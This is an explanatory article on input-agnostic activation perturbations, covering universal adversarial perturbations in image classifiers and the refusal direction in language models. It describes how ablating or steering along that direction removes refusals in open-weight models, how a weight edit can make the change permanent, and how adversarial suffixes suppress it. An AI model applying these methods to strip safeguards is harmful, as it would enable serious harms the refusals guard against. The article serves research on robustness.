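# Input-agnostic activation perturbations and refusal training in language models

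## What is an input-agnostic activation perturbation, and whom does it threaten?

Developers train chat assistants to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. As a model reads a prompt and writes an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can alter them midway. An input-agnostic activation perturbation alters them by the same fixed rule whatever the prompt. In many openly available models, one such perturbation suppresses most refusals. Researchers in computer vision had already found a similar weakness in image classifiers, which mislabel most photographs when someone adds the same faint pattern to each one. They developed a good deal of theory and a number of defences in response. It is far from obvious how much of that work applies to refusal, and the comparison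 depends on the definitions, which come from the work on images.

### From one image to most images

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a label. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a change people can hardly see could make a neural network mislabel a picture. In the best-known case, a classifier labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after it, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced that kind of picture in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by changing each number by only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

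Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose part of a classifier multiplies each of n numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Changing every number by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. This shift grows with n, even though each number changes by only ε. For a picture of 150,000 numbers, with m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the total shifts by 10.5.

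*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the adversarial perturbation of an image x as the shortest vector r for which the classifier labels x + r differently from x. The decision boundary between two labels is the set of points where the classifier scores both labels equally. If the classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses its label by the sign of f, the boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. The shortest path from x to that surface runs along w, the boundary normal, and has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. Real networks have curved boundaries, so the DeepFool method treats the boundary as flat near the image, takes a step, and recalculates from the new position until the label changes. Each image needs its own calculation.

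Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, dropped this dependence on the image. They looked for a single vector v, chosen in advance, to add to every picture, and they imposed two conditions on it:

1. The length of v is at most ξ.
2. For at least a share 1−δ of images x, the classifier labels x + v differently from x.

The definition needs both conditions. A vector long enough to overwhelm every photograph would change nearly every label, but that result would be uninformative. A short vector that works on only one image is just an input-specific perturbation. In the experiments, ξ was 2,000 and the average image had a length of about 50,000, so the perturbation was about 4% as long as the image. The second condition also refers to a particular population of images, so a vector that is universal for holiday photographs could fail on X-rays.

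The same work includes a variation that matters for language models. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network to resist these patterns, they kept the direction of v fixed but let its length depend on the image. They used x + αv, where α is the smallest number that changed the label. The images then share a universal direction, along which most of them change label at different distances. A universal perturbation is stricter because it also uses the same distance for every image.

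### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention part that brings in information from earlier tokens and a second part that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector at that layer.

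*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as built around a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. That result stays in the sum until another layer cancels it. The same is true of a vector that an outsider adds between two layers, because the sum doesn't record where its terms came from. This is why such a simple intervention can have orderly effects in later layers.

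Activations are long lists of numbers. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined OLMo 2 1B, a small research model with 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model with publicly downloadable weights, has 93 layers and activations of 7,168 numbers, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Many small changes can therefore add up here too, though an activation has fewer numbers than a photograph.

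Kimi K3 also departs from the plain running sum. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, it connects layers through "attention residuals", which score earlier contributions for importance, whereas the standard design simply adds them. A vector inserted at one layer may therefore reach later layers with a weight that varies from prompt to prompt. Most of the research on refusal used models with the plain sum, so its results need retesting on designs like this one.

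### Refusal as a trained decision

After its first round of training, a model will continue a request for a phishing email much as it continues any other text. To teach it to refuse, developers then collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that training sets, which stay the same from prompt to prompt) to make the refusal more probable. For the first token of the refusal, training lowers −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. This quantity is zero when the model is certain to begin with that token and large when the token is improbable. Other developers use preference optimisation, in which they show the model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one, which for a harmful request is the refusal.

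Refusal training is meant to stop a capable model from helping with serious harm. Labunets names writing software exploits and assisting with biological threats as examples. Companies that host their own models also add monitoring and access controls. Refusal training makes a harmful answer improbable but can leave the underlying knowledge intact, so a person who undoes the refusal may get the full capability back.

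Refusing or complying is a decision between two outcomes, so the vocabulary of image classifiers fits: the decision boundary is now the set of activations at which the model is equally inclined to refuse and to comply. The two conditions on a universal perturbation need more care. An attacker wants only the switch from refusing to complying, so the share 1−δ should run over harmful requests alone, and it then corresponds to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the attacked model complies. (The opposite error, refusing a harmless request, goes by the name of over-refusal.)

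The bound ξ loses its original purpose, since nobody inspects an activation the way a person looks at a photograph. Instead, the attacker is limited by the need to keep the model writing competent text. This requirement is vaguer than a limit on length, and it makes success harder to measure, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't refuse either. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) therefore scored each answer in two ways, by searching it for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and by having a second model judge whether the content was unsafe.

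### Two ways to change an activation

Call the activation h. Steering replaces it with

h + αv,

where v is a fixed vector and the number α sets the strength and the sign. Many uses of steering have nothing to do with attacks. *Metacognitive Steering* (2026), for instance, applies the idea to scientific judgment in a trillion-parameter open model.

Directional ablation takes a direction r, scaled to length 1, and replaces h with

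h − (h·r)r.

The product h·r measures how far h extends along r. Ablation subtracts this component and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged. For refusal, the usual estimate of r is the difference in means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, rescaled to length 1. Whether a single direction of this sort controls refusal is an empirical question.

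A two-dimensional example shows how the interventions differ. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let h = (5, 5). The component of h along r is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Steering with v = r and α = −5 subtracts (3, 4) and gives (2, 1), whose component along r is 2. Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6) and gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0. The table adds two more activations with the same r and α.

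| Activation h | Component along r | After steering | Component | After ablation | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | (−2, −1) | −2 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 |
| (−5, 0) | −3 | (−8, −4) | −8 | (−3.2, 2.4) | 0 |

Steering moved all three points by 5 in the same direction. Ablation moved them by 7, by 3, and by 3 the opposite way, always along the line that r defines. So steering is a universal perturbation in the strict sense, with v scaled by α as the fixed vector. Ablation applies the same rule to every input, but the displacement varies and only the direction is universal. It resembles the variation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used in retraining, except that they had to consult the classifier to find the smallest α that changed each label. Ablation's distance is calculated from the activation, regardless of where the boundary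 is.

That can help or hurt the attacker. Suppose the model refuses whenever the component along r exceeds 1, so that it refuses on the first two activations in the table but not the third. Steering with α = −5 makes the model comply on the second but leaves the first at 2, where it still refuses. Ablation makes it comply on both. If the boundary is at −1 instead, ablation sets every component to 0, which is on the refusing side. The model then still refuses the first two prompts and also refuses the third, which it used to answer. Steering with α = −9 would have made it comply on all three. Ablation suppresses refusal only if the model complies when the activation has no component along r, which the formula does not guarantee.

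Anyone who knows α and v can reverse steering by subtracting αv. Ablation can't be reversed this way because it discards information. It maps both (5, 5) and (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), and no later layer can determine from that point which was the original.

### Who can reach the activations

The classic attack on an image classifier changes the pixels of a picture, which anyone who submits the picture controls. Activations, by contrast, exist only inside the machine that runs the model. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has none and can at most send queries. Perturbing activations is mainly a white-box attack, so there are fewer possible attackers than in vision, though still many.

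The threat comes mostly from people who hold open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and change its activations, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copy. Anyone who has the weights could also retrain the refusals away, but activation attacks are more convenient. Arditi and colleagues point out that removing a direction takes no gradient-based training and no examples of harmful answers. They also show that an edit to the weights can reproduce the effect of ablation exactly, so one person can do the work and pass the altered model on to others who don't know the method.

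Someone who steals the weights of a closed model is in the same position, as is an insider with access to them. Labunets counts both as realistic cases, along with open release. For companies that keep the weights of their strongest models private, the strength of refusal against this kind of attack therefore matters mainly if their security fails.

Some services run the model themselves but let customers supply a steering vector. Customers can't see the weights, which makes finding a harmful vector harder, but they might bring one estimated elsewhere or unknowingly install one that somebody else has poisoned. The provider can at least inspect or limit the vectors it accepts.

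The provider has full access to the model. Software for serving models at scale can now read and alter activations during text generation, so a provider can monitor the model or reverse the sign of the perturbation to push activations towards refusal. The provider has little reason to attack its own product, but an intruder who gained control of that software could alter activations without stealing the weights.

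People who can only type prompts cannot add a vector to a model's activations, but they can still influence those activations, which are all computed from the prompt. Arditi and colleagues found that appending certain adversarial strings to a request suppresses the refusal direction. Prompt-only users have to search for text that produces the shift they want, whereas someone with the weights can add it directly.

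How much this matters depends on what downloadable models can do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes each leading open model's score on a common index and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Companies may reach the same scores earlier with models they keep private, so the true gap is probably longer. Still, an ability that a hosted service restricts with monitoring and access controls tends to be available in a downloadable model within half a year, and refusal is often the main safeguard left there. For example, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an October 2026 report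 that the open model GLM 5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases.

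## Why can one perturbation fool an image classifier on most images?

A perturbation designed for one photograph pushes it across the nearest part of the classifier's decision boundary. Photographs of a teapot and a wolf lie far apart in a space of 150,000 dimensions, each near a different part of the boundary, so it isn't obvious why one short vector should move both across. Some explanations are based on the shape of the boundary, and others on the patterns the classifier has learned to recognise.

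### The 2016 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their universal perturbations by starting with v = 0 and working through a set of training images one at a time. If adding the current v already changes an image's label, the procedure moves to the next image. Otherwise it uses DeepFool to find the shortest extra vector that takes the perturbed image across the boundary, adds this vector to v, and shortens v if it now exceeds the limit ξ. It repeats passes through the images until v changes enough of their labels. This is not guaranteed to work, because a correction for one image can undo the progress on others, and the limit on v's length means that corrections can't just keep accumulating.

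The method worked on all six networks tested. Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and tested on 50,000 photographs not used to compute it. One set of perturbations had a total length of at most 2,000. In the other set, no pixel value could change by more than 10, where the largest value in an average picture is about 250.

| Network | Labels changed, length at most 2,000 | Labels changed, no number altered by more than 10 |
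|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new photographs, so v must rely on something that images have in common. There are also many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the order of the training images, they got a different v each time, and any two of these were nearly perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them never exceeded 0.1). Although the procedure doesn't target a particular label, most of the perturbed images ended up in a handful of classes, which the researchers called dominant labels.

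### Normals that point in similar directions

The perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. On CaffeNet, a random vector of length 2,000 changed 10% of the labels, while the universal perturbation of the same length changed 85%. In 150,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given boundary normal, and only about 1/√150,000, or 1/387, of the vector's length lies along that normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most photographs. Dividing that by 387 gives a typical distance to the boundary of about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as a perturbation designed for one typical photograph needs to be.

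To find out what the images had in common, the researchers computed the boundary normal at each of many photographs, scaled every normal to length 1, and made the normals the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the columns, taken together, extend along each of a series of perpendicular directions. These values fell off quickly, whereas they declined slowly when the researchers substituted random vectors. Most of the normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

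A perturbation inside that subspace should be more likely than usual to cross many boundaries. The researchers tested this with a random vector of length 2,000 from the subspace of the 100 strongest directions, and it changed nearly 38% of labels on new images. Random vectors of the same length from the whole space changed only 10%, while the perturbation their procedure found changed 85%. At the time they attributed the gap between 38% and 85% to the procedure's search for the best direction in the subspace, but a year later they gave a different explanation.

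### If the boundary is flat

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, proved two theorems, one for each of two descriptions of the boundary. Both measure length in units of the distance from an image to the boundary, so that r(x), the shortest perturbation that takes image x to the boundary, always has length 1. (Real images lie at varying distances, and the simplification is only for convenience.)

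In the flat model, the boundary near x is a plane perpendicular to r(x), and x + v lies beyond it when v·r(x) is at least 1, so the sign of v matters. If a classifier has two labels and a single flat boundary, a vector that pushes images from left to right changes the label of everything on the left but moves images on the right deeper into their own region. With balanced classes, no single vector can fool more than half the images. The first theorem is therefore about a universal direction, and it counts an image as fooled if either x + v or x − v gets a new label.

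Suppose the normals lie near a subspace S with m dimensions, in the sense that the part of each r(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. (Here ξ measures how far the normals stick out of S, and has nothing to do with the earlier limit on length.) Then for any δ there is a vector of length at most

ρ = √(em) / (δ(1 − ξ)), where e ≈ 2.718,

that fools the classifier, with one sign or the other, on at least a share 1 − δ of images.

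The proof picks v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. For a fixed image x, the part of r(x) outside S is perpendicular to v, so it doesn't affect v·r(x), and the part inside S has length at least 1 − ξ. In m dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 1/√m along any fixed direction, so v·r(x) has a typical size of at least ρ(1 − ξ)/√m. By a standard result on random vectors, the component is smaller than δ/√(em) with probability at most δ. When the component is at least that large, the formula for ρ makes v·r(x) at least 1 in size, so v or −v fools the classifier on this image with probability at least 1 − δ. This holds for every image, so the share of fooled images, averaged over all choices of v, is at least 1 − δ, and some v must do at least as well as the average.

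The bound is loose. For m = 1, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.1, it gives √2.718/0.1, or about 16.5. But in this case every normal lies on the same line, and a step of length 1 along that line is enough. The proof allows for random vectors that are almost perpendicular to a normal, and in one dimension there are none. When m is large, the bound is less loose but still about twice the length a random vector needs (16.5√m compared with roughly 8√m). A carefully chosen v can be shorter still.

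The bound is too loose to be useful for real networks. In a linear classifier with L labels, the normals span L − 1 dimensions, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and δ = 0.1 the bound is about 521. The universal perturbations of 2016 had a length of about 40 in the same units. The normals of deep networks typically span even more dimensions than there are classes, which raises the bound further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded from this that the flat model doesn't fully explain how vulnerable these networks are. Their experiments are better evidence for that than the bound, since a flat boundary with a universal direction of length 40 is consistent with an upper bound of 521.

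### If the boundary bends

A curved boundary offers another way across. Put an image at the point (0, 0) and the nearest boundary point at (0, 1), and let the boundary be the parabola

y = 1 − κx²/2.

The boundary's curvature at the top is κ, which is positive when the boundary bends around the image. Moving straight up from the image, along the normal, reaches the boundary at a distance of 1. Moving sideways, at right angles to the normal, reaches it where y = 0, at a distance of √(2/κ). That distance is 10 for κ = 0.02, 2 for κ = 0.5, and 1.41 for κ = 1. If the boundary is flat, κ is 0 and moving sideways never reaches it. When κ is positive, steps to the left and right both reach the boundary, so the sign of a sideways step doesn't matter.

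In these units κ can't be more than 1, because the nearest boundary point is assumed to be at distance 1 from the image. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, state the general rule that the boundary point closest to an image can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature, 1/κ, exceeds the distance to the boundary. With κ = 8, for example, the formula gives a sideways path of 0.5, but the parabola then comes within 0.48 of the image, off to either side, which contradicts the assumption. The sideways path can't be shorter than 1.41, so for a given image it is never the shortest perturbation. Curvature matters because images whose normals have nothing in common can still share a sideways direction.

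The second theorem makes this precise. Suppose there is an m-dimensional subspace S such that, for almost every image, the boundary bends around the image with curvature at least κ in a share 1 − β or more of the directions in S. Then some vector of length at most

ρ = (2/κ)·√(2 ln(2/δ)/m) + √(2/κ)

changes the labels of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. This is a universal perturbation in the strict sense, with one vector and one sign. (In the paper, κ is half the ordinary curvature used here, so the second term reads κ^(−1/2). The paper also prints the inequality that defines the curved model the wrong way round, but the proof uses the correct one.)

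In the proof, v is again a random vector from S. The first term in the formula accounts for vectors that lean away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows because a random vector in a large subspace is close to perpendicular to any given normal. The second term is the sideways distance on the parabola. With κ = 0.5, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.98 + 2 = 2.98. The flat model's bound is 165 for the same m and δ.

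Even slight curvature of the decision boundary is enough to account for perturbations of the length found in 2016. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, a curvature of about 0.017 guarantees a universal perturbation of length 40. For this, the theorem requires the curved description of the boundary to hold up to a distance 40 times that of the nearest boundary point. This is a considerably stronger condition than curvature in the usual sense, which describes a surface only very close to one point.

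### The test on CIFAR-10

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked whether real networks have such a subspace, using the small network LeNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. For each of 100 training images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed how the boundary curves there in every direction. They averaged the results and kept the few directions with the largest average curvature. On 1,000 other images, the boundary bent around the image, on average, along random directions in the subspace spanned by these directions, as long as the subspace was small.

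Next they drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary random noise fools the network on most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images. The 2016 procedure did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals, which is the one to use under the flat model, did clearly worse.

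They also looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundary. Slices along random directions were nearly flat, but slices along universal perturbations from the 2016 procedure were strongly curved, even though that procedure doesn't use curvature. From all this they concluded that curvature is "the governing factor" in robustness to universal perturbations. It would explain why so many nearly perpendicular universal perturbations exist, since almost any vector in the curved subspace works as one. They suggested that it also explains why retraining a network on a few perturbations helps so little, and why perturbations transfer between networks, since the networks' curved subspaces overlap.

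The sign problem also suggests that curvature matters. If every image had only one boundary nearby and it was flat, v and −v could never both move the image across it, so random vectors would fool the network on at most half the images on average. A rate of 85% is far above that. This doesn't prove that the boundaries are curved, because with ten classes an image has several boundaries around it, and −v may cross a different one from v.

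Curvature may not be the cause, though. In most image classifiers the boundary consists of a huge number of flat pieces, so strictly speaking its curvature is zero or undefined everywhere. The measured values come from comparing slopes at points a small distance apart, which describes the shape on a somewhat coarser scale. The results can depend on the method, and Paiton and colleagues developed a new one partly to correct errors in earlier estimates. They applied it to 50 boundary points of larger networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every point the boundary bent around the image in some directions and away from it in others, and in normally trained networks the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning away from the image. These results are consistent with the second theorem, which needs positive curvature only within one subspace. But the new measurements do not test whether different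 images share the positively curved directions.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by two of the researchers behind the 2017 theorems, raises a more basic objection. It notes in a footnote that how easily a classifier can be fooled on an input depends on the distance to the boundary, not on the boundary's shape. It adds that in neural networks, the curved directions and the vulnerable directions seem to be correlated. This is a much more cautious claim than calling curvature the governing factor. The CIFAR-10 test shows that looking for curvature is a good way to find universal perturbations, but it doesn't explain why the boundary should bend along the same directions at so many different images.

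### Directions that the classifier uses to recognise things

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offered an answer. They borrowed the curvature method but applied it one class at a time, looking for the directions in which the boundary around "frog", for example, is most curved. They then added increasing amounts of each direction to various images and measured the network's score for "frog". For some directions, the score rose steadily whatever the image. The network classified a picture of a deer with a faint diamond pattern on top as a frog. Other directions made it classify frogs as something else.

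The curves for different images had almost the same shape and differed mainly in height. Jetley and colleagues describe this as approximate additive separability. If d is the amount of the frog direction in an image and the rest of the image is z, then the frog score is roughly

G(d) + H(z)

for some functions G and H. Changing d then raises the score by nearly the same amount whatever the rest of the picture contains. The image becomes a frog as soon as that increase exceeds the lead of the class currently in front. This explains universality more directly than the theorems do, because it says why one change has similar effects on unrelated images. It also explains the dominant labels, on which the geometric theorems are silent: each direction belongs to a class, and a perturbation along it sends images to that class.

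The scores were also roughly symmetrical, so adding or subtracting the same pattern could push an image towards the same class. Jetley and colleagues suggest that this comes from the variety of natural images. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector has to ignore whether the pattern is lighter or darker than its background. A score that rises in both directions produces a boundary on both sides of the image, which matches the positive curvature in the parabola. On this account, the boundary's shape is a by-product of what the network has learned to detect.

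To check that the networks rely on these directions, they projected each image onto the most curved directions for each class, discarded the rest, and had the network classify what remained. A fairly small number of these directions often preserved most of the accuracy, while the same number of flat directions preserved little. To classify ordinary images, the network therefore needs the same directions that an attacker would choose.

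It follows that blocking them should reduce accuracy. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking images from 227 pixels a side to 100 and enlarging them again before they reached the network AlexNet. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%. Perturbations designed separately for each image, using the original network, now fooled it on 41.65% of images instead of 100%, but making them ten times as large raised the rate to 88.30%.

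When they replaced the curved directions with the strongest singular directions of a collection of DeepFool perturbations, which approximate the boundary normals, they got much the same accuracy curves. Slope and curvature thus lead to similar sets of useful directions. This doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 test, which measured how well random vectors fool a network, not how much accuracy a subspace preserves. But it suggests that the 2017 paper drew too strong a conclusion from the difference between its two subspaces.

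### Features that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a network can learn to recognise frogs by a faint diamond pattern because such patterns help predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary has changed every image, within some limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not robustly useful. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour robust features over non-robust ones.

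In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training picture a random new label and added a small perturbation, computed separately for each picture, that made a standard network predict that label. They then trained a fresh network on the perturbed pictures with the new labels. Nearly all of these labels look wrong to a person, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "ship". Yet the new network scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gives 95.3%. It had evidently learned something from the perturbations that helped it recognise real ships. This accounts for where the vulnerable directions come from, which the geometric explanation leaves open. It also gives a reason why independently trained networks share weaknesses, since they learn from similar data.

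The experiment concerns perturbations made for individual images, however, and universal ones behave differently. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, ran it both ways on a ten-class selection from ImageNet. Training on image-specific perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, and training on universal ones gave only 23.2%. They also varied the number of images that each perturbation had to work on:

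| Images each perturbation had to fool | Accuracy of a network trained on the result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

A perturbation that has to work on many images evidently loses most of the subtle signal, and what remains is easier to see. Enlarged for viewing, the universal perturbations contained recognisable birds, dog-like heads and outlines of cars, and the patches that looked most like the target class were also the most effective on their own. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent when Park and colleagues shifted them sideways or upwards, whereas image-specific perturbations fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels. So non-robust features explain image-specific perturbations rather well but universal ones only in part. The recognisable shapes are also hard to reconcile with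 the results of Jetley and colleagues, who found no clear resemblance between their directions and the corresponding classes, although the two groups used different networks and different ways of finding perturbations.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view of universal perturbations by another method in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They fed a network an image alone, a perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and compared the full lists of class scores. With a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation and had near-zero correlation with those for the image. The network was responding to the perturbation and treating the image like background noise. With an image-specific perturbation, the scores for the sum instead followed those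 for the image, and the perturbation alone contained little evidence for any class. This explains universality without any claim about curvature, since a universal perturbation already contains strong evidence for a class, and that evidence is much the same whichever image it is added to. Unlike the theorems, though, this account doesn't estimate how large a universal perturbation has to be.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are truly useful, arguing that usefulness should be judged across several ways of training a network, not just one. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) instead propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap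 slightly. Each overlap causes a little interference, and an attacker can combine many small interferences to activate a feature that isn't there. In small artificial networks, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition mostly went with greater vulnerability, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, they showed only that such training reduced superposition, and their evidence was indirect. Universal perturbations are not among the six phenomena they say superposition might explain, but the overlap between two directions is the same for every image, so an attack that exploits it could plausibly work on many images.

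### Networks that have learned nothing, and networks that have

Some untrained networks have universal perturbations, so universality can't come only from learned features. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) studies networks that compute a weighted sum of simple units. Unit ℓ responds to an input x with w_ℓ·x if that is positive and with 0 otherwise, and its weight in the output is a_ℓ. The output rises fastest in the direction given by the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ over the units that are active at x. This direction depends on x, but with random weights about half the units are active at any input, and the sum of a_ℓw_ℓ over all the units has a large component along the sum for any such half. The sum over all the units doesn't depend on x, so it gives a fixed direction. A step along it, forwards or backwards depending on the output's current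 sign, is enough to change that sign, which makes it a universal direction in the terms used here.

Training can produce such a perturbation for a different reason. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied two-layer networks of the same kind, trained on data in well-separated clusters, each with its own label. They proved that an idealised form of standard training produces a network that classifies new data well but changes its answer under a perturbation much shorter than the distance between clusters. The perturbation is the same for most inputs, apart from its sign, and depends only on how the data are distributed, so it works on any network trained this way. Robust networks exist for the same data, but training doesn't produce them. This result is stronger than the 2017 theorems, which assume a boundary of a certain shape without explaining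 how training would produce it. It is also narrower, because the proof covers neither deep networks nor photographs.

All of these results concern images or artificial data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues thought that most of the geometric findings should in principle carry over to language if ordinary distance is a reasonable measure of similarity in the space being perturbed, such as the space of vectors inside a language model.

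## Does one direction control refusal, or do several?

In image classifiers, one perturbation can fool the network on most pictures partly because the boundary normals of different pictures have a lot in common. Arditi and colleagues reported something similar for refusal in 2024, when they found that a single direction mediates it in every chat model they tested. Their result is easy to read as support for three different claims:

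- Control: changing activations along one direction is enough to switch refusal on or off.
- Representation: one direction represents refusal, so a prompt's component along it measures how inclined the model is to refuse.
- Mechanism: one process inside the model produces refusals.

The control claim could be true even if the other two are false, and the experiments since 2024 bear on each of them differently.

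### The experiment behind the claim

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and computed the difference in means at many places in the network, which gave them a set of candidate directions. Some candidates worked much better than others, so the researchers tested them on separate prompts and kept the best one for each model.

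Ablating this direction throughout a model made it stop refusing most harmful requests and give unsafe answers. Adding the vector to the activations of harmless requests made the model refuse those too. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, ran similar tests on three newer models. Subtracting a difference-in-means vector made the models comply with 80% to 85% of harmful requests, and adding it cut compliance with harmless ones to between 0% and 3%.

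Ablation lowered the models' scores only slightly on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. The main exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found drops of 3.0 to 8.3 points across seven models, for example from 55.8 to 47.8 in Gemma 2 2B. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, subjects on which developers train models to be cautious, so the drop may be part of ablation's effect on refusal. A general loss of competence would have lowered scores on the other tests too.

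Arditi and colleagues also found that an adversarial suffix (a string appended to a request) lowered the component of harmful prompts along the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless ones. The attention heads (units in a layer's attention part) that normally contribute most to this component shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. So the direction is suppressed when a text-only attack succeeds, as well as when researchers change the activations directly. But this part of the study covered only one small model and one suffix.

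### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

People often summarize the two experiments by calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. "Necessary" here means that ablating the direction removes most refusals, and "sufficient" means that adding it makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer. Both claims are about rates, and some prompts are exceptions. Both also describe the model under intervention, which may push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces.

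More than one direction can pass both tests. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the model refuses whenever they add up to more than 10. A harmful prompt has the activation (7, 7) and a harmless one has (2, 2). Ablating either number of the harmful prompt reduces the total to 7, and the model complies. Adding 8 to either number of the harmless prompt raises the total to 12, and the model refuses. By the standard of the 2024 experiments, each axis is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, although the two are perpendicular.

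Arditi and colleagues used "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does, and said that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

### A component of zero is not neutral

Calling a direction r necessary because ablating it suppresses refusal assumes that setting the component along r to 0 makes the feature it represents absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) dispute this in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If a model's inclination to refuse is an affine function of the component along r, then the constant sets the level of refusal when that component is 0. This need not be the level for an ordinary harmless prompt, since typical activations are often far from the zero vector.

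Suppose the average component along the direction is 9 for harmful prompts and 4 for harmless prompts. The table compares three ways of suppressing refusal.

| Intervention | Typical harmful prompt | Typical harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracting the difference in means | 4 | −1 |
| Setting the component to the harmless average | 4 | 4 |

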